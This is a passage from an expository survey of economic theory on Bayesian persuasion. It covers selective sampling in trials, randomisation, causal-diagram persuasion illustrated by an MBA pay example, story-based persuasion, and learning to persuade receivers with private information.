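Suppose a treated patient's result is the drug's effect plus his own health, and the researcher treats the healthiest of ten patients. An evaluator who knows this subtracts the average advantage of the healthiest of ten. How much she learns about the drug then depends on how much the selected patient's health varies from one group of ten to the next. If health is normally distributed, the standard deviation of the selected patient's health is about 0.59 times that of a random patient's, so she learns more from the selected patient than from a random one. If health follows an exponential distribution,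 which has a thicker upper tail, the ratio is about 1.24, so she learns less.

For a single result of this kind, Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition under which a larger pool of patients to choose from helps the evaluator. Let *F* be the distribution function of health. A larger pool always helps her if the logarithm of −log *F* is concave, and always hurts her if it is convex. The pool's size makes no difference for the Gumbel distribution, where this logarithm is a straight line. If the researcher also uses the least healthy patients as controls, the evaluator still gains when health is normally distributed. When health is exponentially distributed, the effect on her is ambiguous, because she can learn something about the health of the treated patients from the controls' results.

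An evaluator may even want to encourage selection. In one example with normally distributed noise, the best of four results is more useful to her than two random ones. If results are easy to collect but hard to review, she should ask for the best.

All this assumes that the evaluator knows the size of the pool. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues report that uncertainty about the size tends to hurt her. They also find that selection can help an evaluator who is unaware of it, if she is strongly inclined to reject. Selection makes her approve more often, which may prevent more wrong rejections than it causes wrong approvals.

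### A laboratory test

Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, tested selective sampling with paid subjects in Montreal. They simplified the model so that the evaluator saw the drug's effect at the chosen site directly, and they presented it as a game with coloured balls. Subjects playing the researcher chose the site as predicted 84% of the time.

The evaluators adjusted for manipulation much less than they should have. In both cases tested, a Bayesian evaluator would always approve after an honest trial and never after a manipulated one. When approval was expensive and the evidence was good, the subjects approved 51% of the time after an honest trial and 46% after a manipulated one. When approval was cheap and the evidence was bad, the rates were 60% and 43%. Neither drop was statistically significant. When a computer played the researcher and always followed the predicted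 strategy, the drops were larger and statistically significant, from 65% to 46% in the first case and from 88% to 37% in the second. This suggests that some evaluators facing a human were unsure whether the researcher would manipulate the trial. However, every subject played the honest rounds first, so practice may account for part of the drops.

Manipulation never significantly hurt the researchers in this experiment. The theory predicts that at the highest approval cost it would reduce their approval rate to zero, but the rate rose from 29% to 34%. The evaluators gained from manipulation at the two lower costs and lost at the highest, as predicted.

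### When a sceptical audience makes it worth randomising

In a work published in 1662, Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged doctors who believed in bloodletting to a contest. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, each side would treat its half, and they would count the funerals. Each side would stake 300 florins. Di Tillio and colleagues cite this as an early example of using randomisation to settle a dispute fairly, since each side would have wanted the healthier patients.

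Someone with nobody to convince has no need to draw lots. Let *V*(*e*) be the value she expects from assignment *e*, given her prior. If she picks *e* at random with probability P(*e*), her expected value is

Σ P(*e*) × *V*(*e*),

an average that cannot exceed the largest *V*(*e*). She does at least as well by using the best assignment every time. Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Experimenters*, prove that for almost every prior under which each data point is valuable, one fixed assignment is strictly best.

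They then add an audience whose members hold different priors. The experimenter chooses a design and a decision rule to maximise

λ × (expected payoff under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected payoff under the least favourable prior in the audience).

Suppose a company gives its drug to the patients in odd-numbered beds. A sceptic may believe that those beds are nearer the windows and go to healthier people. Banerjee and colleagues assume that every fixed assignment faces some sceptic of this kind, who would expect to fall short of the best decision by at least ξ even if she learned the exact success rates of the patients tested under each treatment. A fixed assignment then costs the experimenter at least (1 − λ)ξ compared with always making the right decision. A standard randomised trial with *N* patients costs at most √(1/*N*), whatever anyone believes. Randomising is therefore strictly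 better once

*N* > 1 / ((1 − λ)ξ)².

In the example of such an audience, ξ is 1/8. If the experimenter gives herself and the audience equal weight, she should randomise when she has more than 256 patients. If she gives the audience a weight of only 0.1, she needs more than 6,400 patients before the formula guarantees that she should randomise.

Randomisation helps the experimenter only if members of her audience have different priors. If they all shared one prior, she could mix it with her own and choose the best fixed assignment for the mixture. The sceptics' beliefs must also be settled before the assignment is drawn. Banerjee and colleagues point out that Kasy (2016) instead lets the least favourable prior depend on the assignment drawn, which makes randomisation useless. Their own assumption suits a regulator who approves a trial's protocol in advance. Kasy's is closer to a critic who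 searches the finished trial for differences between the groups, and Banerjee and colleagues accept that such a critic may well find one.

They leave conflicts of interest out of the model because, they argue, a Bayesian regulator who distrusted the company could simply prescribe the assignment. But this works only if the company can't influence which patient fills which place. If the prescribed assignment alternates between drug and no drug, the doctor knows what the next patient will get, and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill warned in 1955 that this may bias the decision whether to admit him. The organisers of the 1948 British trial of streptomycin randomised the assignment and kept it in sealed envelopes until each patient had been accepted. But sealed envelopes can fail. Di Tillio and colleagues cite research from 1995 which found that some investigators held them up to the light,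 and that trials with poor concealment reported treatment effects about 40% larger.

A regulator can allow the company some choice without much harm. Banerjee and colleagues consider an experimenter who draws *K* random assignments of *N* patients and uses the one she prefers, for any reason. The loss is at most 2√(ln *K* / *N*), and they suggest keeping *K* no larger than 100 or *N*, whichever is smaller. Suppose the company in the invented example has 1,000 patients, treats half of them, and picks the draw out of 100 that puts the largest number of robust patients on the drug. About 54% of the treated patients would be robust, and the useless drug would appear to raise recovery by about 3 percentage points instead of 16. With 10,000 patients, the apparent effect would be about 1 point.

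## A business school that claims its degree raises pay

The drug company misled its regulator by changing who got the drug, but a business school can mislead its customers without changing or misreporting anything. Everyone agrees that people with an MBA earn more than people without one, but they disagree about why. The degree may raise pay, high earners may be more likely to take the degree, or something else may lead people both to take the degree and to earn more.

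In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who tries to settle this kind of dispute in his own favour. The unknown state is the causal structure. Whereas the prosecutor sent messages about one defendant at a time, this sender chooses which variables the receiver will know about. She sees the true joint distribution of those variables, and he proposes a causal diagram to explain it.

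### Causal diagrams

The diagrams for the fibres and the drug trial are causal diagrams, or directed acyclic graphs, in which no sequence of arrows leads back to its starting point. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, survey how economists and psychologists use such diagrams to describe what people believe about causes. To predict what happens when someone sets a variable by hand, one erases every arrow into it and leaves the rest unchanged. In the barometer example, one represents pushing the needle down by erasing the arrow from air pressure to the needle.

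Three variables in a row can form a chain, a fork or a collider:

chain: *X* → *M* → *Y*

fork: *X* ← *M* → *Y*

collider: *X* → *M* ← *Y*

In a chain or a fork, *X* and *Y* are correlated, but the correlation vanishes among cases with the same *M*. In a collider, *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated overall but become correlated among cases with the same *M*. Suppose a car won't start if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and the two faults are unrelated. Among cars that won't start, the faults are strongly related, because every car with fuel in the tank must have a flat battery.

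In larger diagrams, a set of variables *S* d-separates *X* and *Y* if it blocks every path between them. *S* blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in *S*, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor any of its effects is in *S*. If *S* d-separates *X* and *Y*, they are independent given *S*. Burkovskaya and Starkov assume the converse, called faithfulness, which rules out independence that arises by accident, for instance because two causal effects cancel exactly.

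A diagram is consistent with the data if it implies exactly the independences in the data. Often several diagrams pass this test. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two diagrams on the same variables imply the same independences when they link the same pairs and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. So if a diagram has no such collider, an observer cannot tell which way any of its arrows points.

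Burkovskaya and Starkov distinguish two kinds of receiver. A naive one accepts any diagram consistent with the data. A sophisticated one accepts that *X* causes *Y* only if it does so, directly or indirectly, in every consistent diagram. Neither considers variables she doesn't know about. If there is a hidden confounder, even the sophisticated receiver has a wrong model, so she too is naive in the broader sense used for the judge and the regulator.

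### The campaign

For the sake of argument, Burkovskaya and Starkov suppose that the degree has no effect on pay. Ability and social skills each raise both education and pay, while job tenure raises only pay. (They cite American data in which the effect of education on lifetime earnings is in fact far from zero, though smaller once one controls for other variables.)

The numbers here are invented and are not from their paper. Let *e* be education, *w* pay, *a* ability, *s* social skills and *t* tenure, with

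*e* = *a* + *s* + noise

*w* = *a* + *s* + *t* + noise,

where all the terms on the right are independent, normally distributed and have variance 1. Education then has variance 3 and pay has variance 4, and their covariance is 2. The slope of pay on education is 2/3, and the correlation is about 0.577.

To persuade a naive employee, the school only has to point to this correlation and propose *e* → *w*. A sophisticated employee would refuse, since *w* → *e* fits just as well. So the school also reveals tenure, with the slogan "Experience + MBA = More Pay!" The employee now sees that tenure is correlated with pay but not with education. If pay were the middle of a chain or a fork, tenure and education would be correlated. The only diagram that fits is the collider

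*e* → *w* ← *t*.

She can check it by comparing people with the same pay. Among them, the correlation between education and tenure is about −0.41, because people with longer tenure need less ability and skill to reach that pay. She has learned only true things about the data, and she concludes that the degree raises pay.

Controlling for tenure leaves the slope at 2/3, so the campaign changes only how she interprets the slope. She correctly predicts that other people with one more unit of education earn 2/3 more on average, but she wrongly expects the same gain from taking the degree herself. Choosing to take it would remove the arrows from ability and social skills to education, and the effect on her pay would be zero. She would pay up to 2/3 for a unit of education, and whatever she pays is a loss to her and revenue for the school.

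The deception works because the receiver leaves out hidden variables. If she allowed for them, she could conclude from the same data only that pay does not cause education, because a hidden common cause of the two would fit as well as the school's claim that education raises pay. Burkovskaya and Starkov exclude hidden causes from their main model because, they argue, a hidden cause can explain any data, which leaves the receiver with no clear way to choose. They also discuss a receiver who considers hidden causes only when no other explanation fits. The campaign would persuade her too, because the school's explanation fits the data without a hidden cause.

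### What a sender can establish

Burkovskaya and Starkov's first theorem limits the deception. If *Y* causes *X*, directly or through other variables, no disclosure can persuade a sophisticated receiver that *X* causes *Y*. Hiding variables can shorten the path from *Y* to *X* but can't remove the influence. Burkovskaya and Starkov use a result by Zhang and Spirtes to show that if any diagram is consistent with the revealed data, at least one consistent diagram preserves all such influences. *Y* causes *X* in that diagram, so the claim that *X* causes *Y* does not hold in every consistent diagram.

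If high pay led people to take the degree, tenure would raise education by raising pay. Tenure and education would then be correlated, and pay would no longer be a collider.

A naive receiver has less protection. She may correctly believe that *Y* causes *X* but also believe something false about a third variable. A sender who refutes the false belief can get her to discard her whole diagram and accept his, as long as the data she already had did not settle whether *X* causes *Y* or *Y* causes *X*. Burkovskaya and Starkov call this persuasion by nitpicking.

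If *X* and *Y* are correlated and *Y* does not cause *X*, one or two extra variables are often enough to persuade a sophisticated receiver that *X* causes *Y*. One is enough if it causes *Y* and is uncorrelated with *X*. Tenure meets both conditions here. Burkovskaya and Starkov call such a variable an obvious cause, and it persuades the receiver whether or not *X* causes *Y*.

The other method works only for true claims. It needs two causes of *X* that are uncorrelated with each other and affect *Y* only through *X*. These causes form a collider at *X*, so if the arrow between *X* and *Y* also pointed to *X*, they would be uncorrelated with *Y*. They are correlated with *Y*, so the arrow must point to *Y*. A school whose degree did raise pay could use a scholarship lottery and the distance to the nearest campus as the two causes. In the example, the degree does not raise pay, so both would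 be uncorrelated with pay. Where neither method is available, the sender may need any number of variables to persuade the receiver, or may be unable to persuade her at all.

The second theorem, on how much to explain, assumes that each revealed variable lowers the sender's payoff and that the world is "simple", meaning that if two unlinked variables both directly cause a third, they are uncorrelated. The sender's best choice is then either silence or a diagram with a direct link between *X* and *Y*. The school gains nothing by explaining that the degree brings contacts and that contacts raise pay.

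The proof starts from a set of variables that establishes the claim through intermediate steps and shows that the sender could drop one of the intermediate variables. The sender would need an intermediate variable only if it were part of a loop of four or more variables with a single collider and no shortcut across it. Such loops cannot occur in a simple world. The MBA example is simple because ability, social skills and tenure are uncorrelated.

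### The employer's reply

The employee now asks her employer to pay for the degree. The employer knows the degree is worthless and tells her about ability. Among people of equal ability, the covariance of education and pay is 1 and the variance of education is 2, so the slope falls to 1/2. She adds ability to her diagram as a common cause and keeps the arrow from education to pay. The slope falls to zero and the arrow disappears only when he also tells her about social skills.

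To remove a direct link, a sender must reveal enough variables to d-separate its two ends. If each common cause acts directly on both ends, as here, he must reveal them all. If a common cause affected pay only through job performance, he could reveal job performance instead. With ten equally strong common causes instead of two, the slope would start at 10/11 and still be 1/2 after he revealed nine.

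Even complete disclosure can leave the employee believing that the degree raises pay. If ability were the only common cause, revealing it would remove the direct arrow from education to pay, but she could still believe that the degree raises ability and that ability raises pay, because that chain would fit the data as well as the truth does. With two uncorrelated common causes, she cannot believe this, because they form a collider at education.

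Refuting a false link by reversing it is much easier. The third theorem concerns a receiver whose diagram fits the data she knows but wrongly has *Y* causing *X*. The sender can refute this link with one new variable if he can find an obvious cause of *Y* (one that is uncorrelated with *X*). He needs at most two if *X* really causes *Y*, some variable affects *Y* only through *X*, and the world is simple and "rich", which means that only the true diagram is consistent with the full data. In both cases, the new variables rule out an arrow from *Y* to *X*, as they would for a receiver with no diagram. Burkovskaya and Starkov also show that nobody can refute a true link.

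So the employer would have done better to speak first. Suppose he had told her about a scholarship lottery, which affects education but has nothing to do with pay. The only consistent diagram would have been

lottery → *e* ← *w*,

in which high earners go on to take degrees. This is false as well, but it would have kept her from enrolling. The school could not then have answered with tenure, because no diagram fits all four variables: tenure requires the arrow between education and pay to point to pay, and the lottery requires it to point to education. After the school's campaign, the lottery is useless to the employer for the same reason. It would refute the employee's diagram but leave him with no consistent one to offer.

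Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that whoever speaks first has an advantage. But a receiver who considers hidden causes when no other explanation fits would do so here. From tenure and the lottery together, she could work out that education and pay share a hidden cause, without anyone telling her what it is.

### What the employee has to know

All of this assumes that the employee knows the exact joint distribution of every variable she has heard of. Burkovskaya and Starkov say they make this assumption to set aside estimation problems, which might make persuasion harder or easier.

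The assumption matters much less for the school than for the employer. She needs only three facts to follow the school's argument: pay rises with education, pay rises with tenure, and education and tenure are unrelated. To follow the employer's argument, she has to compare people who are equal in both ability and social skills, and she is unlikely to observe either trait directly. Suppose she sees a test score for each trait, equal to the true trait plus an independent error of variance 1. Each score is a proxy, an observed variable that carries information about a hidden one. Controlling for both scores lowers the slope only to 1/2, the same as if the employer had revealed one of the two traits perfectly. With imperfect measurements, the employer may never be able to remove the link.

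Limited data can also hide a flaw in the school's argument. People who study longer have usually worked for less time, so suppose education and tenure have a correlation of −0.1. An employee who knew the whole distribution would see all three variables were correlated, and she could no longer tell the direction of any causal arrow. But in a sample of 100 people, a standard test at the 5% level would miss a correlation of this size about five times in six.

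Burkovskaya and Starkov cite an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen (2025) in which subjects were good at rejecting models that contradicted the data. But the sophisticated receiver must find every model that fits the data, which is harder.

### Fitting a wrong diagram to true data

Spiegler, in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?*, starts from nearly the opposite assumption. People cannot take in a distribution over many variables as a whole, so they use a causal diagram to assemble it from a few correlations. They learn correctly how each variable depends on its supposed direct causes, and then multiply:

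*p*ᴿ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = Π *p*(*x*ᵢ | supposed direct causes of *x*ᵢ).

This recovers the true distribution if the diagram is consistent with the data, as it is for the school's collider. Otherwise, the result can be wrong even though every factor is right.

Suppose that promotion requires both a degree and a sponsor. Half of all employees have a degree. Of these, 90% have a sponsor, against 10% of the rest, so 45% of employees get promoted. An observer believes in the diagram

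degree → promotion ← sponsor

and sees only whether a person has a degree. Since her diagram has no link between degrees and sponsors, she gives a degree holder a 50% chance of having a sponsor and therefore of promotion. The true figure is 90%. She correctly gives everyone else no chance. Her estimates average 25%, against a true rate of 45%, so they violate Bayes-plausibility.

Spiegler proves that a person's estimates are right on average for every distribution if and only if her diagram is "perfect", meaning that any two direct causes of the same variable are linked. The observer's diagram lacks this link, which is a form of correlation neglect. In Spiegler's main application, the public believes that output and monetary policy affect inflation independently, and a central bank can exploit this to keep inflation above what people expect on average. The bias disappears for any diagram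 if all variables are normally distributed.

A wrong diagram can still exaggerate a correlation between normal variables. Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss (2020), in *Cheating with Models*, ask by how much. Their analyst fits a diagram to true data before an audience that checks only whether it gets the distribution of each single variable right. If the true correlation is *r* and the diagram has *n* variables, the estimated correlation is almost always at most

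(cos(arccos(*r*) / (*n* − 1)))ⁿ⁻¹.

The analyst reaches this limit with a simple chain from the first variable to the last. In the invented education and pay data, adding one variable could raise the correlation from 0.577 to 0.79, and adding two could raise it to 0.86. With enough variables, he can bring it as close to 1 as he likes.

In data from the World Health Organization, urban population and deaths from liver cancer have a correlation of 0.05. When Eliaz and colleagues place coal consumption between them in a chain, the estimated correlation rises to 0.43. The longer version of the paper, *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2019), shows that an analyst who can pick from only ten candidate variables can exaggerate the correlation modestly, while one who can pick from hundreds can come near the limit.

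Neither of Burkovskaya and Starkov's receivers would accept such a chain if she knew all the variables in it. The chain implies that its two ends are independent given the variable between them, and she could see that they are not. Because she knows the whole distribution, no one can exaggerate the correlation to her, but the school can still misrepresent the cause.

### Stories that fit too well

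In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019), the receiver adopts the sender's story if it makes the evidence she has seen at least as probable as her own default story does. In one example, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes. An investor who assumes a constant success rate gives the next venture a 57% chance of success. The sender says that things changed after the second failure, which raises the figure to 80%. The investor accepts this even if the old story is true, because the record has a probability of 8.3% under the new story and 1.7% under the old one.

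A story that fits well cannot move beliefs far, since evidence that was likely all along is no reason to change one's mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that

best possible fit = 1 / movement,

where movement is the largest ratio, over all states, of the new probability to the prior. To take the standard judge from 0.3 to 0.5, the prosecutor needs a movement of 5/3, so his story can give the evidence a probability of at most 0.6. This is the same calculation that limited him to a 60% conviction rate when he designed the investigation. Here it limits only how well his story fits.

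He can therefore get convictions in far more than 60% of cases. Suppose the only evidence is the toss of a fair coin, which the judge rightly thinks has nothing to do with guilt. After heads, the prosecutor says that guilty defendants always produce heads and innocent ones do so with probability 3/7. His account gives heads a probability of 0.6, while hers gives it 0.5, so she adopts his and convicts. After tails, he says the same about tails. She convicts everyone, because she never considers what he would have said if the coin had landed the other way.

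Competition undoes this, because a defence lawyer can reply that the coin was bound to land heads whether or not the defendant was guilty. That story fits the evidence as well as any story can, and it leaves the judge's probability of guilt at 0.3, so she acquits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show more generally that if the evidence is completely open to interpretation, a juror who hears both sides decides as she would have without the evidence.

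This rule would also change the dispute over the MBA. Burkovskaya and Starkov point out that when receivers judge stories by how well they fit the data, each new speaker can win them over with a slightly better story, so whoever speaks last has the advantage. The receiver in their own model keeps her diagram until the data refute it, and never returns to it afterward.

### Explaining only part of the evidence

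The school chooses both the evidence and its interpretation. Burkovskaya and Starkov name three other works in which a sender controls both: *The design and interpretation of information* by Ichihashi and Meng (2021), *News media as suppliers of narratives (and information)* by Eliaz and Spiegler (2026), and *Strategically controlling worldviews* by Ba and colleagues (2026). They say their own sender differs because it can disclose only whole variables, not particular values of them.

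In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen (2019) study a sender whose messages have several parts. The receiver doesn't know the sender's policy. With each message, he truthfully tells her how often some of its parts occur in each state, and she ignores the parts he doesn't explain.

Suppose the standard prosecutor issues a report with two parts, one on fibres and one on footprints. If the defendant is guilty, both parts are incriminating, and the prosecutor explains one of them at random. If the defendant is innocent, only the fibres are incriminating with probability 3/7, only the footprints with probability 3/7, and neither with probability 1/7. When only one part is incriminating, the prosecutor explains that part and ignores the other.

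If the prosecutor explains the fibres, the judge learns that they incriminate every guilty defendant and 3/7 of innocent ones. This likelihood ratio is the same as under the best policy in the standard case, so her belief in guilt rises to 0.5 and she convicts. The same happens if he explains the footprints. He therefore wins convictions of all the guilty and 6/7 of the innocent, or 90% of defendants. A judge who knew the whole policy would see that a report with only one incriminating part always concerns an innocent defendant.

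With a three-part report, the prosecutor can convict everyone by giving each innocent defendant exactly one incriminating part and explaining only that part. He no longer needs commitment, because every report he sends leads to a conviction. This works only if the judge doesn't know his policy. Eliaz and colleagues also consider a sender who can't tell whether his receiver knows the policy. With a two-part report, if at least half of all judges know the policy, the prosecutor can't convict more than the 60% of defendants he convicts in the standard case.

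## A receiver with a private source the sender cannot see

Some receivers reason correctly but have a source of information that the sender never sees. A judge may talk to a witness in private, and a shopper may read reviews on another website. The sender then sees responses to his messages that depend partly on this hidden information.

*Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* credits Kolotilin and colleagues (2017) with the first study of a privately informed receiver. In their model, the receiver chooses between two actions, and her information is independent of the sender's. In the case below, both have evidence about the same state, so their evidence is correlated.

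### A judge with her own test

The numbers in this example are invented. The judge of the standard example has a private test that is right 80% of the time, both for guilty and for innocent defendants. The prosecutor can condition his messages on guilt. He knows how accurate the test is, but he never sees its result. The diagram is

message ← guilt → test

and the judge bases her verdict on both the message and the test.

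Let *p* be the public posterior, the probability of guilt given the prosecutor's message but not the test. A positive test multiplies the odds of guilt by 4 and a negative one divides them by 4. So after a positive test the judge convicts if *p* is at least 0.2, and after a negative one only if *p* is at least 0.8. Between these two values she follows the test, and the probability of a conviction is 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*). The prosecutor's payoff is therefore

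0 if *p* < 0.2

0.2 + 0.6*p* if 0.2 ≤ *p* < 0.8

1 if *p* ≥ 0.8.

The textbook policy, which is best against a judge with no test, now yields a conviction rate of only 30%, the same as full disclosure. It brings 60% of defendants to a public posterior of 0.5, where the judge convicts half of them, and it clears everyone else. The prosecutor would do better by disclosing nothing, since at the prior of 0.3 the judge follows her test and convicts 38%.

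The concavification has corners at 0.2 and 0.8, so his best policy induces those two posteriors. They average to 0.3 if 0.2 has probability 5/6 and 0.8 has probability 1/6, and the conviction rate is

5/6 × 0.32 + 1/6 × 1 ≈ 0.433.

To produce these posteriors, he sends a strongly incriminating message about 4/9 of guilty defendants and 1/21 of innocent ones, and a weak message about everyone else. The judge convicts after the strong message regardless of her test result. After the weak message, a positive test makes her just willing to convict.

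For every hundred defendants, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 38 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Textbook policy | 30 | 6 | 6 | 88 |
| Best policy | 43.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 80 |

The judge is right 10 percentage points more often than in the standard example, but the whole gain comes from her test. Under the prosecutor's best policy, following the test is always one of her best choices, so his messages don't make her right more often. She would be better off if he didn't know about the test, because he would then use the textbook policy and she would be right 88% of the time.

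A more accurate test does not always hurt the prosecutor. If the test is right less than about 71% of the time, his best strategy is to clear some defendants completely and make the case against the rest so strong that the judge convicts them even after a negative result. This gets 50% of defendants convicted with a 60% test and about 42% with a 71% test. With a 76% test, however, the share rises to nearly 44%, because the judge trusts the test more and will convict on a positive result even when the prosecutor's own case is weak. Beyond that point, greater accuracy hurts him again.

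Like the standard policy, this one fails if the prosecutor is slightly wrong about the judge. If the test is right only 79% of the time, the judge no longer convicts after the weak message and a positive result, and the conviction rate drops from 43.3% to 16.7%. If it is right 81% of the time, the judge no longer convicts after the strong message and a negative result, and the rate is 37.6%. Leaving a margin helps here too. Aiming for posteriors of 0.22 and 0.82 gives a conviction rate of 42.1% with an 80% test and tolerates an error of two percentage points in either direction.

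### Learning which receiver one faces

A prosecutor who tries many cases can learn how judges respond. Work on this kind of learning starts from *Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2020), in which a sender faces a receiver in each of *T* rounds. The sender knows which types of receiver exist and what each type wants, but not which type comes next, and an adversary may have chosen the sequence to make his task hard. The measure of his success is regret, which is how much less he gets than he would have from the best single policy chosen with hindsight.

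The sender has infinitely many policies to choose from, and a small change in policy can make his payoff jump. Castiglioni and colleagues show that he needs to consider only finitely many. He can restrict himself to the posteriors at the corners of the regions where each type's best action stays the same. For the standard judge, these posteriors are 0, 0.5 and 1, which leaves him two policies to compare, full disclosure and the textbook policy.

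Now suppose that no judge has a private test, but some convict when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5 and others only when it is at least 0.8. The prosecutor can also use a policy that induces posteriors of 0 and 0.8, under which either type of judge convicts 37.5% of defendants. Under the textbook policy, lenient judges convict 60% and strict judges convict nobody. The textbook policy is therefore better if more than 62.5% of judges are lenient, which the prosecutor has to find out.

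If the sender learns the receiver's type after each round, his total regret grows no faster than √*T*. If he sees only her action, the bound in the original paper is *T*^(4/5). *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) lowers that bound to √*T*, up to logarithmic factors, and shows that no algorithm can do better. In both cases the average regret per round goes to zero.

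The obstacle is computing time. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that, unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false, no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time per round can bring the average loss to zero, or even guarantee that it stays below any fixed level short of the maximum. This holds even if the sender always learns the type after each round.

### How verdicts reveal a hidden test

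The judge with the private test acts like a mix of two types. After a positive result she acts like a judge who convicts at 0.2, and after a negative one like a judge who convicts at 0.8. But her type is correlated with guilt. Tests come out positive for 38% of all defendants, and a prosecutor who assumed the same rate after every message would choose the right policy but expect to convict 48.3% of defendants. He would actually convict 43.3%, because only 32% of defendants who get the weak message test positive, since most of them are innocent.

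Vurankaya and Topcu (2026), in *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, study a sender who doesn't know what the private source reveals. Their example is an online marketplace whose customers also consult a review site. In each round the sender announces a policy, observes the state and sends a message. The receiver combines this message with one from her private source and picks one of two actions. The source works the same way in every round, and its message is independent of the sender's given the state. The sender knows the prior, both parties' payoffs and the number of possible private messages. He sees the receiver's action but not her private message.

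This is enough because he also sees the state. If the judge had no private source, everyone about whom the prosecutor sent the same message would get the same verdict. With the source, verdicts after the same message differ between guilty and innocent defendants, and only the source can explain the difference. For the 80% test, the acquittal rates are:

| Public posterior | Guilty people acquitted | Innocent people acquitted |
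|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100% | 100% |
| From 0.2 up to 0.8 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.8 or more | 0% | 0% |

As the public posterior passes 0.2, the acquittal rate falls by 80 percentage points among the guilty and 20 among the innocent, which are the probabilities of a positive test in the two groups. At 0.8, the rate falls by another 20 points among the guilty and 80 among the innocent, the probabilities of a negative test. So each drop corresponds to one private message, and its size in each state equals the probability of that message in that state.

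With more states, the number of regions in which the receiver responds differently can grow exponentially, and testing each of them would take far too long. Vurankaya and Topcu avoid this by moving along a single line through the space of beliefs, from states where the receiver prefers one action to states where she prefers the other. Along the line, the frequency of each action in each state changes only in one direction, and it changes at most once for each private message. The algorithm then works as follows:

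1. It picks a random line, so that two jumps are unlikely to lie too close together.
2. It finds the jumps by repeatedly halving the interval that contains them. To measure the frequencies at a belief, the sender uses a policy that induces this belief as often as possible, and he counts actions separately for each state.
3. It estimates the size of each jump, and separately locates the boundary at which the receiver changes her action.
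4. It computes the best policy for the estimated source, keeping a margin from every boundary, and uses it for all the remaining rounds.

The sender could in principle calculate the boundaries from the sizes of the jumps. But he needs to know the boundaries much more precisely than the jumps, because a small error about a boundary can do a lot of damage, as the 79% test shows. He can locate a boundary just by asking which side of it a belief lies on, and each answer halves the remaining uncertainty.

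The regret is at most of order *T*^(3/4), again apart from logarithmic factors, and it grows only polynomially with the number of states and private messages. The exponent comes from balancing the loss during the sender's experiments against the loss afterwards. Suppose he measures frequencies to within ε and keeps his experiments a distance *z* away from certainty. He then needs about 1/(*z*ε²) rounds of experiments, because close to certainty one of the states hardly ever occurs. Afterwards he loses about *z* + ε in every round. With *z* and ε both equal to *T*^(−1/4), both losses are of order *T*^(3/4). To halve his average loss, he needs sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when regret grows like √*T*. Vurankaya and Topcu do not know whether a better rate is possible.

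The guarantee requires the receiver to have a strict preference in every state. Each region of beliefs must also contain a point well away from its boundaries, and the sender must know how far away. The last step of the algorithm takes exponential time. Nobody knows whether a fast method exists for a receiver with two actions, even if the sender knows the private source.

Vurankaya and Topcu cite an impossibility result by Bollini and colleagues (2026) for a closely related problem, Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. If the leader doesn't know the possible types of follower and sees only the followers' actions, in general no algorithm can bring the average loss to zero. The result does not carry over directly to persuasion, because the state gives the sender a clue about the receiver's private message, and the leader has no such clue. The prosecutor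 would lose this clue if he never found out who was guilty. He also needs to be able to experiment, which someone with only the records of past cases cannot do.

### A receiver who knows she is being studied

The judge in this model decides each case without considering future ones. If she expects to meet the same prosecutor again, she has a reason to mislead him. She can acquit when she would rather convict, so that he thinks she is more sceptical than she is and brings her better evidence.

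Li and Lin deal with this problem for a sender who is trying to learn the receiver's prior. She has no private source, but she plans ahead and discounts each later period by a factor γ below 1. The sender runs each experiment until the message he is interested in has occurred, records her action, and then repeats the same policy for *m* more periods before he makes any use of it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she can gain at most

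γ^(*m*+1) / (1 − γ)

from a false response. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 65 periods this is less than 0.01, so she will lie only if she is almost indifferent between her actions anyway. In that case her lie hardly affects the estimate.

The sender's regret is then at most of order (log *T*)², because he needs about log *T* experiments with a delay of about log *T* after each. This is far less than *T*^(3/4). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two are about 190 and 32,000. The sender learns faster because a receiver without a private source responds predictably to a given message, so he can answer each question by observing one action. When the receiver has a private source, he has to estimate frequencies, which takes many observations.

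The sender learns more slowly when the receiver is more patient. Li and Lin prove that if she doesn't discount the future at all, the sender's regret grows in proportion to *T* whatever algorithm he uses.

But a sender who knows the receiver's prior can also gain more if she is patient, because he can reward her later for obeying him now. In one of Li and Lin's examples, three states have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The receiver gets 1 for matching her action to the state, while the sender gets 1, 1/2 or 0 when she takes the first, second or third action, whatever the state. Without information she picks the third action and gets 0.5. The best policy for a single period gives the sender 0.7, but over two periods he can average 0.775 from a fully patient receiver. In the first period he recommends his favourite action in every state, which gives her only 0.2. In the second he gives her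 much better advice, which gives her 0.8, but only if she obeyed in the first. Otherwise he tells her nothing. Li and Lin show that the sender can learn just as fast when his regret is measured against this higher payoff, as long as the receiver discounts the future.

The standard prosecutor could not gain this way. Any convictions beyond 60% are of innocent people, and each leaves the judge with one fewer correct decision. To compensate her, he would have to give up at least as many convictions later.

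### When the sender does not know the prior

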